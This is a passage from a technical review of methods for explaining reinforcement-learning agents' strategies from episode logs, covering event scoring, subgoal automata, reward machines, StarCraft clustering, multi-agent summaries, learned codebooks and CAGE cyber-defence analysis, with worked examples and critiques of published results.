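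Suppose, using invented figures, that the trained agent in Dungeon Crawler collects the key in 30% of episodes, whether or not it kills a monster, and that the random agent collects it in 8%. Comparing the two agents gives the key a score of 0.22, which matches the published average. Comparing the trained agent's successes with its failures gives 0. In this example, training made the agent better at collecting keys, but the key had nothing to do with killing monsters. The published scores fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that the key matters.

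A random agent is a sensible baseline for finding out what training changed, but the analyst should compare all the episodes of both agents. Selecting episodes by outcome would mix the effect of training with the difference between success and failure. The analyst needs both successes and failures from the same agent to find out what separates them, and even then an easy layout could produce both the behaviour and the success.

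Vadakattu (2023), in *Strategy Extraction for Transfer in AI Agents*, a short paper on the same project, describes running the trained agent to collect both sets of episodes. Vadakattu reports the same figures for the main strategies, 100% for "power-up, ghost" and 98% for each of the weapons. If the two papers used different negative episodes, these strategies do not depend on that choice, which would be unsurprising because the rules of the games require them. The short paper does not list "key, monster", which would be a more informative test of whether the choice matters.

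### Episode length

Before the researchers matched the lengths, the power-up appeared in 100% of both the positive and negative episodes. Its score would have been max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, so the filter would have deleted the most important event in the strategy.

The longer an agent wanders, the more likely it is to collect a power-up. If a random agent had a 1% chance of collecting one at each step, it would collect at least one in about 20% of 22-step episodes and in more than 99% of 500-step episodes. The score of 0.8 therefore shows that the trained agent collects a power-up sooner than the random one, and the score would change with the size of the maze or the length of the pieces.

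Shortening the negative episodes is a reasonable correction, but it helps only when they are longer than the trained agent's episodes. If the random agent dies quickly, its episodes are shorter, and the researchers leave both sets as they are. Almost any event could then look important just because the trained agent lived long enough for it to happen.

### Strategies that the scores leave out

Every Pacman episode contains moves, so the method removes them and cannot find any strategy based on movement. An agent that waits beside a power-up until the ghosts come close gets the same summary, "power-up, ghost", as one that takes it at once and chases them. Since the agent has only five moves to reach a ghost, this difference in timing may account for most of the skill.

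The method also cannot show that an agent succeeds by avoiding something, because the formula sets negative differences to 0. If the event of interest is opening the door, four of the six invented maze episodes from earlier contain it and two do not.

| Event | Episodes with the door opened | Episodes without | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect key | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
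| Collect coin | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bump into wall | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Try locked door | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The method would correctly extract "key, door". But it would omit that the episodes in which the door was not opened had more collisions, and that one of them included attempts to open the locked door. Reporting the negative differences separately would preserve both facts.

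### Trying out the extracted strategies

Vadakattu and colleagues judged whether their strategies were expected or reasonable, and left transfer to other games for future work. Other researchers have had an agent follow sequences extracted from logs. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) describes a system that learned from human demonstrations in Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools. The system reduced each demonstration to 19 kinds of change in the player's inventory, and represented each kind by a letter from the code biologists use for amino acids. It then aligned the best demonstrations, ranking shorter ones higher, to get a common sequence. The agent started by running trained sub-agents in the order of that sequence, and improved through further reinforcement learning.

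Because the common sequence comes only from the best demonstrations, it can include steps that poor players take just as often. This is a bigger problem for explaining why some attempts succeed than for getting an agent through the task.

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that did use failures. In 2007, Torrey and colleagues looked for a series of actions that distinguished episodes that reached the goal from those that did not. They then learned rules for when to take each action, and had an agent in a new task follow this strategy for some steps to estimate how valuable the strategy's actions were. Reusing a strategy this way can show that it is helpful, but the original agent may not have been following it.

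### Automata from successes, dead ends and unfinished episodes

The subgoal automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues are another way of using labelled episodes. An automaton is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. In the coffee task described earlier, the automaton starts in a waiting stage, moves to a second stage when the agent reaches the coffee, and then moves to a success stage when the agent reaches the office. If the agent steps on a decoration in either of the first two stages, the decoration breaks, the automaton moves to a failure stage, and the episode ends.

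The learning program receives coded episodes that reached the goal, hit a dead end, or ran out of time. It searches for the smallest automaton that ends in success for every episode that reached the goal, in failure for every dead end, and in neither for the unfinished episodes. The agent keeps playing during the search, and when an episode contradicts the current automaton, the program adds it to the examples and searches again. A single episode can therefore lead to a different automaton, whereas one episode in 100 usually changes a Vadakattu score by only 0.01.

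The coffee task needed an average of 6.6 examples. A task of visiting four places in order needed an average of 32.5, made up of 1.7 successes, 11.6 dead ends and 19.2 unfinished examples. The successes show which routes work, and the other examples rule out automata that are too simple. The automaton has a separate stage for dead ends, so it can also represent what the agent has to avoid, which the Vadakattu scores cannot.

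However, the automaton describes what the task requires, and two agents that behave quite differently could produce the same one. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used it for training, learning a separate policy for each stage. To describe a particular agent, an analyst would also have to describe how that agent gets from one stage to the next.

The choice of alphabet matters here too. When the researchers gave the program only the events each task needed, a task involving both coffee and mail took 46% fewer examples and the automata took 92% less time to compute, but choosing those events requires already knowing the task.

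The search for the smallest automaton can also remove necessary steps. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give the example of adding an event *g*, meaning "goal achieved", to the alphabet. The program could then return an automaton with a single rule, that *g* leads to success. This automaton would fit every episode the agent could produce, but it would omit any step involving coffee.

The same would happen with Pacman's ghosts. The agent can kill a ghost only after collecting a power-up, so the smallest automaton for killing a ghost would need only the symbol for the kill. It would leave out the power-up as redundant, although the power-up is the other method's main finding from the same episodes.

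To keep such a step, the program needs examples of episodes that cannot happen, such as one in which *g* occurs without coffee. No log contains them, so the agent or the analyst has to work out what the environment does not allow.

### When the labels contain errors

These automata depend on correct labels, and later work has relaxed that requirement. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, study reward machines, which are automata that also specify rewards. In one of their examples, 2 of the 108 squares in an office have coffee, and a sensor detects it with 99% accuracy whether or not it is there. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there is any is

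(0.99 × 2) ÷ (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the reports are false because squares without coffee are much more common than squares with it. The same arithmetic applies to any automatic labeller of logs, including a language model, when the event being labelled is rare.

Parac and colleagues give each example a weight, so the learning program can ignore some examples to get a simpler machine. In most of their tests, agents that used the learned machines did about as well as agents with handmade ones. The original method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues generally did well with perfect labels but much worse when the labels had errors. With 80% reliable sensors, the new method coped with tasks that required visiting three places in order, began to struggle with four, and did very badly with five, because episodes without labelling errors become exponentially rarer as the task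 gets longer.

Turning uncertain labels into definite ones can be risky. In one test, treating an event as real when its probability exceeded 0.7 worked well. Raising the threshold to 0.9 rejected every event, and the program could not learn a machine.

The mix of examples also affected what the program learned. A random policy breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee, so without a correction the first machine contained only the rule about avoiding decorations. Parac and colleagues fixed this by giving successes, dead ends and unfinished episodes equal total weight. A trained policy keeps to a few good routes and rarely produces the failures and detours that the program needs, so they generated extra examples from the previous machine. This sped up learning considerably in the task where they tested it.

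Because the program can ignore some examples, it may learn a machine that recognises only A in a task that the agent can complete by visiting either A or B. In one constructed case, a second rule adds 6 points of complexity, while ignoring the visits to B adds a penalty of only 5. The program therefore chooses the simpler machine, which leaves out half of the agent's successes.

Success in training is weak evidence that a learned machine describes the task accurately. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, agents did better with the learned machine than with the correct handmade one. The learned machine was slower to mark the task as finished in response to false signals. Parac and colleagues mention interpreting the intentions of AI systems as a possible future use.

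*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) learns the state labels as well as the automaton. Its negative examples are pairs of episodes that must end in different stages. A solver looks for state labels and transitions that meet this requirement for every pair. Nobody has to label each state by hand, but the solver does not give the labels meanings, so somebody still has to decide what the states that share a label have in common.

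### Strategies defined by milestones

Acharya and colleagues' milestone method relies most heavily on an expert. In the fuel-pod grid, the expert's milestones produced seven labels for the agent's steps, such as "agent at goal" and "agent at fuel closest to agent".

The list of milestones limits what the summary can report. If the agent takes a detour to escape the adversary and then picks up a fuel pod, the steps of the detour get a fuel label, because the fuel is the next milestone and escaping is not a milestone. A label can also change while the agent heads for the same pod, because the fuel labels depend on where the agent and the adversary are at each step. The pod may be labelled as the one closest to the goal at first and as the one closest to the agent later.

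Acharya and colleagues excluded failed episodes when they trained the decision tree that predicted these labels, so the tree describes only successful episodes and cannot show whether failed ones went differently. They trained another tree to predict success or failure from the starting positions alone. It was right for 87% of test episodes, but its score fell to 66% when successes and failures were given equal weight, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the 87% came from one outcome being more common.

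An advantage of milestones is that a reader can see exactly what the expert put in, whereas the Vadakattu scores combine the effects of the alphabet, the random agent, the episode lengths and the threshold. But the labels are only as good as the expert's idea of the task. Acharya and colleagues suggest that techniques such as clustering, which groups similar episodes automatically, could do some of the expert's work.

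## Grouping and compressing whole episodes in StarCraft and other tasks

Clustering groups episodes by a measure of similarity instead of the expert's list of milestones. The analyst then has to work out what the episodes in each group have in common. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) clustered battles in StarCraft II, a war game in which each side commands many units at once. They then searched for logical formulas that described each group.

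### Three agents in the same kind of battle

The agent starts at the bottom of the map with infantry and has 250 steps to destroy an enemy command centre at the top. Three lanes lead there, and impassable terrain blocks each one with probability one half. In half of the battles, artillery guards the command centre. Two smaller buildings stand halfway up the map, and an agent that defeats the defenders of one usually gets reinforcements. The most useful is the Starport, which supplies aircraft that can cross any terrain and that no enemy in this task can shoot down.

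Sequeira and colleagues recorded 1,000 battles by each of three agents. The first, the "expert", followed six rules the researchers had written, such as attacking the command centre directly if the middle lane was clear and nothing guarded the building. The second was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the third chose its orders at random.

| | Expert | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
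| **Share of episodes** | | | |
| Destroyed the command centre | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| Lost all its units | 19% | 24% | 63% |
| Ran out of time | 29% | 64% | 34% |
| **Share of time steps** | | | |
| No action (no-op) | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| Targeting a type of enemy | 36% | 64% | 69% |
| Moving and ignoring enemies | 0% | 68% | 69% |
| Moving and fighting on the way | 40% | 79% | 67% |
| Advancing towards mobile enemy units | 5% | 31% | 13% |
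| Advancing towards the command centre | 8% | 28% | 14% |

The shares of time add up to more than 100% because an agent can give different orders to different types of unit at the same step.

The trained agent did nothing, targeted enemies and made plain moves for almost the same share of the time as the random agent. Yet it lost all its units in 24% of battles, compared with 63% for the random agent. Counting only types of order would have missed most of what training had changed. The bottom two rows, which record where the units were heading, show a much larger difference between the agents.

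The trained agent's better survival does not necessarily mean that it played better. Its defeat rate was 39 percentage points lower than the random agent's, but its victory rate was only 9 points higher. The other 30 points were battles that ran out of time.

### Features chosen with the expert in mind

Sequeira and colleagues described every step of every battle with 51 features: 25 for conditions, such as whether a Starport is present, and 26 for the agent's actions. They chose the groups of units that the features refer to "based on domain knowledge and the expert policy", aiming for the smallest set that would meaningfully describe the agents' strategies.

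They also set the thresholds by hand, checking that each feature described the game accurately. For example, a force counts as "advancing" on another if it moves within 1.15 radians, or about 66 degrees, of the direction towards it. This definition is generous, since a force moving in a random direction would count as advancing about 37% of the time.

Recovering the expert's rules is a limited test because there is already a feature for each thing the rules refer to: blocked lanes, guards, aircraft, the Starport and the relative strength of the two sides. Success shows that the search works when the analyst already has the right features.

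The trained agent may depend on things the vocabulary leaves out. It spent 68% of the time ordering some of its units to one of 24 squares on the map while ignoring enemies. The expert never gave this order, and the features record which units received it but not the destination. The "advancing" features recover part of this information, but they cannot distinguish a retreat to a safe corner from a detour around an obstacle.

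### Turning a battle into a list of numbers

To compare battles of different lengths, Sequeira and colleagues converted each one into a list of numbers. For each condition, they counted the steps at which it held, giving later steps less weight. Step 100 had about 37% of the weight of the first step.

These totals do not show what followed what, so for actions they used the sequence graph transform. For any two symbols *u* and *v*, it computes

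ψ(*u*, *v*) = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ exp(−κ(*m* − *l*)),

where the sum runs over every pair of steps with *u* at step *l* and *v* at a later step *m*, *N* is the number of such pairs, and κ sets how quickly the weight falls as the steps get further apart. The result is high when *v* tends to come soon after *u*.

The robot that scans (S) and pushes (P) makes a simple example. In SPSPSP, a scan comes before a push in six pairs: three are one step apart, two are three steps apart and one is five steps apart. With κ = 1, the average weight is (3 × 0.368 + 2 × 0.050 + 0.007) ÷ 6, or about 0.20. Here are all four values for both episodes:

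| Symbols | SSSSSSP | SPSPSP |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, later scan | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Scan, later push | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Push, later scan | 0 | 0.26 |
| Push, later push | 0 | 0.10 |

The transform clearly separates the two episodes without requiring the analyst to decide whether to count steps or unbroken runs, but the analyst still has to choose κ. Sequeira and colleagues set it to 1, intending to capture long-term relationships. The average battle lasted more than 150 steps, yet with κ at 1, two actions five steps apart get less than 2% of the weight of two adjacent ones. The numbers therefore mostly reflect actions that occurred within a few steps of each other.

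Many features can be true at once in StarCraft, so the researchers extended the transform to cover every pair of features, including pairs in which one or both are false. After they removed numbers that never varied, each of the trained agent's battles had 5,305 numbers for actions and 60 for conditions. They had also tried using the transform for all features, but preferred the mixture because it gave "better separated, more meaningful clusters". They therefore chose the measure of similarity partly by looking at the groups it produced.

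### The trained agent's four clusters

The clustering program started with each battle in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between two groups by their most dissimilar pair of battles, one from each. The researchers scored the results for two to ten groups on how far apart the groups were relative to the spread within them. Four groups scored best for both the expert and the trained agent.

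They clustered 900 battles per agent. The expert's clusters were similar in size, with between 207 and 245 battles each. The trained agent's were very uneven:

| Battles | What the researchers saw in the replays |
|---|---|
| 535 | Usually tries to capture a smaller building, then wanders around the middle of the map, apparently avoiding the enemy |
| 158 | Captures the Starport, then attacks the command centre with aircraft |
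| 2 | Too few to describe |
| 205 | Loses all its units while trying to destroy a smaller building |

Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the number of clusters can be a good guide to the number of different strategies. The trained agent's results only weakly support this, because one of its four clusters contains just two battles and another contains 59% of the total.

The clusters reflect battle outcomes and map layouts as well as the agent's strategy. One of the 51 features records whether the agent has any units left, so the program can group defeats together even if the agent played them in the same way as its other battles. The researchers describe one of the expert's clusters as battles with a clear path to the command centre, and another as battles with a blocked path and no Starport. These clusters are useful for seeing how the expert responds to different maps, but an agent that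 always played the same way could also produce separate clusters if the maps differed enough.

### Describing the clusters in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds words such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. An agent that attacks 95% of the time would fail a formula that requires it always to attack, so Sequeira and colleagues relaxed the logic to let the analyst require an action for a certain share of the time.

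Searching for whole strategies would have produced too many combinations, so they searched for shorter "tactics" that fit one of two templates:

- *Condition, then action*: at some point condition *C* holds, and from the next step the agent does *A* for at least a share *r* of a period of *d* steps.
- *Action, then goal*: at some point the agent starts doing *A* for at least a share *r* of the time, until goal *G* is reached.

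The program filled these templates with the hand-built features. With 25 conditions and their opposites, 26 actions, 15 values of *d* and four of *r*, the first template alone allows at least 78,000 formulas. The program cannot produce a description such as "keeps its units close together", because no feature measures how close together the units are.

To rank the formulas, the researchers compared the share of a cluster's battles that satisfied each one, *p*, with the share of the random agent's battles that did, *q*. If *p* was at least as large as *q*, the score was

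*p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)),

and otherwise it was zero. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Some of the results for the expert are convincing. In every battle in one cluster, the expert had aircraft at some point and then used them to target the command centre for at least 60 steps in a row. The random agent never did this. The pattern matches the expert's second rule, to attack with aircraft whenever it has them.

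Others are based on very few battles. Sequeira and colleagues say the formulas for another cluster recovered how the expert chooses its target by comparing the strength of the two sides. In one of these formulas, the expert has the advantage and then targets the command centre for 50 steps. This formula held in 2% of the cluster's 245 battles, or about five. The related formula, for evenly matched forces, held in 3%.

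Another problem with the random baseline is that the researchers compared each cluster with all of the random agent's battles, including those on quite different maps. In the expert's clear-path cluster, the command centre had no defenders at some point in 100% of battles, compared with 52% for the random agent. Much of this gap probably comes from the map, because the game determines at the start whether artillery is placed there. Comparing each cluster with random battles on similar maps would remove this confounder.

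The formula also gives very high scores to anything the random agent never did. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers replaced zero with a tiny number, which their highest score of 23.03 implies was one ten-billionth. A formula that holds in half of a cluster's battles and none of the random agent's therefore gets 10.82, while destroying the command centre, which happened in 72% of battles compared with 4% of the random agent's, gets only 1.83. Vadakattu and colleagues' rule for events missing from the negative episodes has a similar weakness.

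In Sequeira and colleagues' results for the trained agent, the formulas for two clusters, one of 205 defeats and one of just two battles, have probably been swapped. The formulas given for the 205 defeats include the destruction of both smaller buildings in 100% of the cluster's battles, but the agent destroyed both in only 5% of its 1,000 battles, or about 50. The rates published for this cluster are all either 100% or 50%, as one would expect from two battles. The formulas listed for the two-battle cluster have rates such as 96% and 85%, which two battles cannot produce, and the first is that the agent lost all its units.

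If the formulas for the two groups were swapped, the researchers explained a group of 205 battles with formulas that came from only two. They did not interpret the formulas for the 205 battles because they thought those formulas covered only two. They also found the formulas they did interpret consistent with what they had seen in the replays. This would show that a description can seem to fit a group of episodes even when it comes from a different group.

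### Compressing the actions of a team

Clustering leaves the analyst with groups of long episodes. Researchers at Singapore Management University have worked on shortening the episodes of teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their first paper, in 2023, covered a StarCraft battle between two sides of four tanks. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) covered a longer task in which four tanks fight and then travel through eight points on a map. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) added two simulated physics tasks and a test in which agents followed the summaries.

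The method begins with an episodic memory, a neural network that stores events and episodes as separate units an analyst can read. At each time step, the network receives every agent's action and the time, and finds the most similar stored event. If the match passes a threshold called vigilance, it treats the two as the same event. Otherwise it stores a new one. At the end of an episode, it matches or stores the whole episode in the same way. To preserve the order of events, it gives the latest event a strength of 1 and weakens earlier ones by a fixed fraction at every step.

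In one of the physics tasks, three agents carry a ball on a shared platform. From 1,000 episodes with 99,964 time steps, the memory stored 3,883 events and 59 episodes. These counts depend on the vigilance setting. The researchers required a perfect match for events but a similarity of only 0.25 for episodes. A stricter setting for episodes would have stored more of them, so 59 is not a count of the team's strategies.

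Next, the program divides an episode into equal intervals and averages the stored events in each one. It keeps an action only if at least *M* agents performed it, and merges neighbouring intervals with the same result. Wai and colleagues used *M* = 2. Here is the summary they got for four tanks that have to defeat an enemy force and reach a single target, with their interpretation of each line:

| Steps | Actions kept | Interpretation |
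|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | west | away from enemies |
| 4–6 | south, north | spread out |
| 7–9 | west | away from enemies |
| 10–12 | east | advance |
| 13–15 | attack enemy 1 | focus fire |
| 16–18 | attack enemy 4 | focus fire |
| 19–25 | attack enemy 2 | focus fire |
| 25–30 | attack enemy 3 | focus fire |

This is far easier to read than 30 steps of orders to four tanks, but the memory contains no positions. The log records that the tanks went west, and a person who knew the map added "away from enemies". The researchers also describe the order of attack as a set of priorities, but the tanks may have fired at whichever enemy came into range first. Wai and colleagues say that future versions could include information about the state.

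### What the threshold removes

The rule that at least two agents must perform an action filters out whatever one agent does alone, as if it were noise. In the first ten steps of the published log from the platform task, two agents always pushed up and to the left. The third agent did the same only twice, and otherwise pushed straight up or up and to the right. Applying the rule to these steps leaves only "up-left" and drops the third agent's other pushes, which may have kept the platform level.

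With only two agents, as in the other physics task, *M* = 2 keeps an action only when both agents do the same thing, so the summary omits any division of labour.

The length of the intervals also matters. For the eight-point task, Wai and colleagues tried different numbers of intervals and chose 60 as the best, which reduced a winning episode of 254 steps to 26 lines. In the first 76 steps, the tanks move around and attack four enemies in turn. Every line after that pairs a direction with "no action". In the standard version of this StarCraft environment, only destroyed units take "no action", so the second half of the summary probably describes a team that had lost at least two of its four tanks. A reader could not tell this from the symbols and might think that some tanks waited while others went ahead.

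### Running the summary as a plan

Wai and colleagues tested their method by having the tanks carry out the summary of the single-target battle. The original policy won 93.7% of battles. Tanks that followed the summary won 93.2%, over ten runs of 1,000 battles each. The researchers then changed parts of the summary:

| Plan | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Summary as extracted | 93.2% |
| "South, north" at step 4 changed to "west, north" | 88.1% |
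| "West" at step 8 changed to "north, west" | 69.9% |
| Spreading out removed | 19.8% |

This is much stronger evidence than a count of patterns because the researchers changed the behaviour and measured the effect. The result shows that spreading out matters for winning this battle and that the compression kept enough detail to win.

The test does not show that the policy works like the summary. The researchers rate this battle as low in randomness, so a fixed list of moves can succeed without reacting to anything. The policy receives observations and may respond to them. If the enemy started on the other side of the map, the policy might adapt, but the fixed list would still send the tanks west. Repeating the test in the physics tasks, where starting positions vary at random, would show how much of the policy's skill the summary leaves out.

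Both papers also asked people to rate the summaries. In the 2026 study, 31 participants watched ten StarCraft episodes, first without and then with an explanation, and gave scores from 1 to 5. The median scores were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness in the single-target battle, and 4.0 and 3.9 in the longer task. Satisfaction was 3.8 in both.

The 2024 paper reports 86.67% agreement for the simple battle and 83.33% for the longer one. Participants answered six questions about each of five games. The percentages match 26 and 25 out of 30, so they are probably shares of questions rather than people.

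Participants rated the summaries as fairly clear. One question asked whether the explanation "contains accurate information", but the ratings are poor evidence of accuracy because participants had only the video to check the explanation against. The study did not ask them to predict what the tanks would do next.

### Letting the data supply the symbols

All these methods begin with symbols that somebody defined. Many logs contain only raw numbers, such as a robot's speed, and the bag-of-patterns method turns these into symbols automatically. It slides a window along the log, rescales the numbers in each window to the same average and spread, cuts the window into segments, and gives each segment a letter according to how high its values are. The letters from each window form a short word, and each episode becomes a table of how often each word occurs. Episodes with similar tables go into the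 same group.

The analyst doesn't have to define "accelerating", but does have to choose the length of the window, the number of segments and the number of letters. With three letters, the speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 become "aacc", and with four they become "abcd". The speeds 10, 20, 30, 40 give the same words, because rescaling removes the difference between a slow robot and a fast one. The table also leaves out the order in which the words occurred. If the log already consists of symbols, the same approach amounts to counting n-grams.

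Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had a neural network learn the symbols. The network reads a stretch of states and actions and turns each moment, together with what came before it, into a list of numbers. It then replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed-size set of lists that it also learns. Each codebook entry serves as a symbol. Another part of the network uses these entries to predict the following states, and training adjusts the whole network, including the codebook, to reduce the prediction errors.

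Similar moments can still get different codes, so Rishav and colleagues merged the codes into larger clusters. They linked each pair of codes *i* and *j* with a strength of

*w*ᵢⱼ = (frequency of transitions from *i* to *j*) + λ × (squared distance between *i* and *j*),

and used spectral clustering, which divides the network of codes where the links are weak. They say that the second term groups similar codes together. As printed, it would do the opposite, because codes that are further apart get a stronger link, so the published formula may contain an error.

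An episode can pass through several clusters, which is the main advantage over grouping whole episodes. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, an episode might go from "moving left" to "filling oxygen" and back. The researchers found ten clusters each in Seaquest and HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot), and twelve in a maze with lava and two goals.

To explain a particular action, they trained a separate model to imitate the behaviour in each cluster, then assigned the action to the cluster whose model predicted it best. This always gives an answer, even if none of the models predicts the action well. The clusters come from recordings of partly trained agents, whereas the actions to be explained come from a new policy trained on those recordings. A good match shows that the new policy acts like some of the agents in its training data, but it could do so for different reasons.

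Rishav and colleagues report that their method outperformed whole-episode methods on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence in four environments. This is good evidence that shorter segments make better explanations than whole episodes. Coherence is the least informative of the three measures because it shows only that a cluster's members are close together under a chosen distance metric.

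### Where the analyst's choices go

Learning the symbols removes one important bias, because the analyst cannot leave out a behaviour by forgetting to define it. It also makes the coding easier to repeat on new data. But the analyst still makes several choices, and these are harder to notice than a list of eight named categories.

One is the number of codes. In the maze, Rishav and colleagues tried codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries. All four predicted future states about equally well, but many entries in the larger codebooks went unused, so they chose 16. For the other two environments, they chose 128.

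Rishav and colleagues also had to choose the weight λ in the formula for the links. They write that every value might produce clusters that correspond to some behaviour. They wanted clusters that people could interpret, so they tuned λ until they got them, and settled on 0.4 for the maze, 0.6 for Seaquest and 0.7 for HalfCheetah. This is sensible if the aim is a readable summary, but it means that the readability of the clusters is not independent evidence that the agent's behaviour divides up that way.

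Similarity can also be defined in different ways. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts a common approach, which converts episodes into lists of numbers and groups those that lie close together, with one that groups episodes by the policy that probably produced them. Suppose a maze agent always heads for the nearest object, which is on the left in one maze and on the right in another. Comparing paths would separate the two episodes, while comparing policies could group them together. The second approach is closer to what people mean by a strategy, but it has to infer the policy from the same logs. The earlier argument about policies that produce identical coded logs also applies to learned codes.

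The training target also affects the symbols. Rishav and colleagues' network is trained to predict states, which does little to make it assign separate symbols to actions that barely change what happens next.

Finally, someone has to name the clusters. The names "crossing lava" and "filling oxygen" are specific enough to check. But five of the twelve maze clusters have names that refer to exploration, and two share the name "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues call another cluster "stuck at obstacle/wall", although they say elsewhere that its meaning is hard to verify by eye.

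### Checking the names

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, replicated a 2023 study by Deshmukh and colleagues that had clustered whole or partial episodes with a learned encoder and described what some of the clusters meant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the descriptions for a simple grid game by turning them into measurable rules and looking for clusters in which more than 90% of episodes followed the rule. For example, an episode counted as "falling into lava" if it had a reward of −1 just before the end.

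All three descriptions passed in the grid game, but only one of three, "filling oxygen", passed in Seaquest. Rishav and colleagues' quite different method also produced a cluster with that name, which makes it less likely to be a labelling artefact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no clear behaviours in the clusters for HalfCheetah or two other Atari games. They had to write most of the code for these environments themselves, so some of the failures may come from differences in the data or settings. They also had limited time to look for other interpretations.

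They then varied the method in the grid game. The three behaviours appeared with two clustering algorithms, one of which does not assume that clusters are round, and two other encoders gave similar results. With 60 episodes, they found a fourth pattern under both algorithms, in which all the episodes in a cluster had the same length, but it disappeared under both with 250 episodes. An analyst who had changed only the algorithm would have concluded that this pattern was a stable feature of the agents' behaviour.

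## Checking action counts against recorded states in cyber defence

A simulator tracks the true state of its world, so researchers can record that state beside each action and check whether the action did what its name suggests. This is a stronger check than watching replays.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2, a competition to build programs that defend a simulated company network. At each step, the defending agent chooses one of 145 actions, such as inspecting a host (a computer on the network) or placing a decoy service. The attacker can target twelve hosts and starts with a permanent foothold on one of them. It follows one of three scripts. B-line heads straight for the server that runs the factory, Meander takes over each part of the network before moving to the next, and Sleep does nothing.

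An attacker first breaks into a host with ordinary user access and then escalates to root access, which gives full control. The defender has two ways to get rid of it:

| Attacker's access to the host | Remove (free) | Restore (costs 1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing to do | nothing to do |
| User | usually works | works |
| Root | fails | works |

The defender's reward at each step is

−0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *r* − 10*i*,

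where *h* and *s* are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access, *r* is 1 if the defender restores a host, and *i* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the factory's server. The best possible score is therefore zero.

### Removals with nothing to remove

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,000 evaluation episodes. This matches the competition's design of 1,000 episodes for each combination of three attackers and three episode lengths. They also modified the runs to record the state of every host.

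Both sides act in every step, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding which side had caused a change. In this game, the direction of the change usually identifies the side, because the attacker's actions only increase its access to a host and the defender's only reduce it. This is harder when both sides act on the same host in the same step. If the host is clean before and after the step, the attacker may have left it alone, or it may have broken in and been removed within that step.

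About 56% of the actions of one entry, from Cardiff University, were "remove", but only 0.26% of its actions were removals on a host where removal could work. An analyst with only the action log would probably miss this and conclude that the agent's strategy was to find intruders and remove them.

Some of this gap could come from the attacker that does nothing, since no removal can work against it. If the figures pool all three attackers equally, excluding it would raise the 0.26% to at most 0.39%.

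Logging the result of each action would not necessarily have helped. The original simulator always reported "remove" as successful, according to the developer guide in *CybORG++*, a corrected version from the Alan Turing Institute. The log would have contained thousands of removals reported as successful.

The 0.26% does not mean that the agent was bad at removing intruders, because it depends on how many there were to remove. These invented agents have the same figures as the Cardiff one:

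| Per 10,000 steps | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove actions | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Removals that could work | 26 | 26 |
| Steps with an intruder that could be removed | 30 | 2,600 |
| Share of those steps in which the agent removed one | 87% | 1% |

Agent A responds to nearly every intruder and spends the rest of its time on pointless removals, while Agent B hardly responds to intruders. To tell them apart, an analyst has to count the steps in which each agent could have removed an intruder as well as the steps in which it did.

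### Is "remove" a default action?

One explanation is that "remove" was the Cardiff agent's default when nothing needed doing. The agent has to choose an action at every step, and "remove" carries no penalty. When there is no intruder, training gives the agent little reason to prefer one harmless, penalty-free action over another, so it could have settled on "remove" more or less by accident.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Sleeping, monitoring, inspecting a host and placing a decoy also carry no penalty, so the lack of a penalty cannot explain why the agent chose "remove" in particular.

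A removal that could not work may have other explanations. The agent may have been trying, too late, to evict an intruder that already had root access. It may also have attempted a removal on a clean host in case the attacker broke in during the same step, since the defender chooses its action without seeing the attacker's current move. Whether this can work depends on the order of play, and published accounts of that differ. The Alan Turing Institute's guide describes the two sides as acting simultaneously, with rules for which action wins, while a later paper from the same institute says that the attacker goes first.

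The state record can distinguish between some of these explanations. The default explanation would gain support if most of the useless removals targeted clean hosts that the attacker was not attacking at that moment, and lose support if most targeted hosts with root access.

Experiments would provide better evidence. Researchers could replace the agent's removals with "sleep" whenever there was no intruder to remove, and see whether its score changed. However, a removal leaves a mark in the information the agent receives about that host. Without the mark, the agent might choose differently on the next step, even if the removal had no other effect.

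Researchers could also retrain the agent with a small penalty for each removal. If the agent was removing by default, it should switch to another action that carries no penalty, but it should still mostly remove real intruders. Retraining several copies without the penalty would show whether they settle on different defaults, as expected if the choice was accidental.

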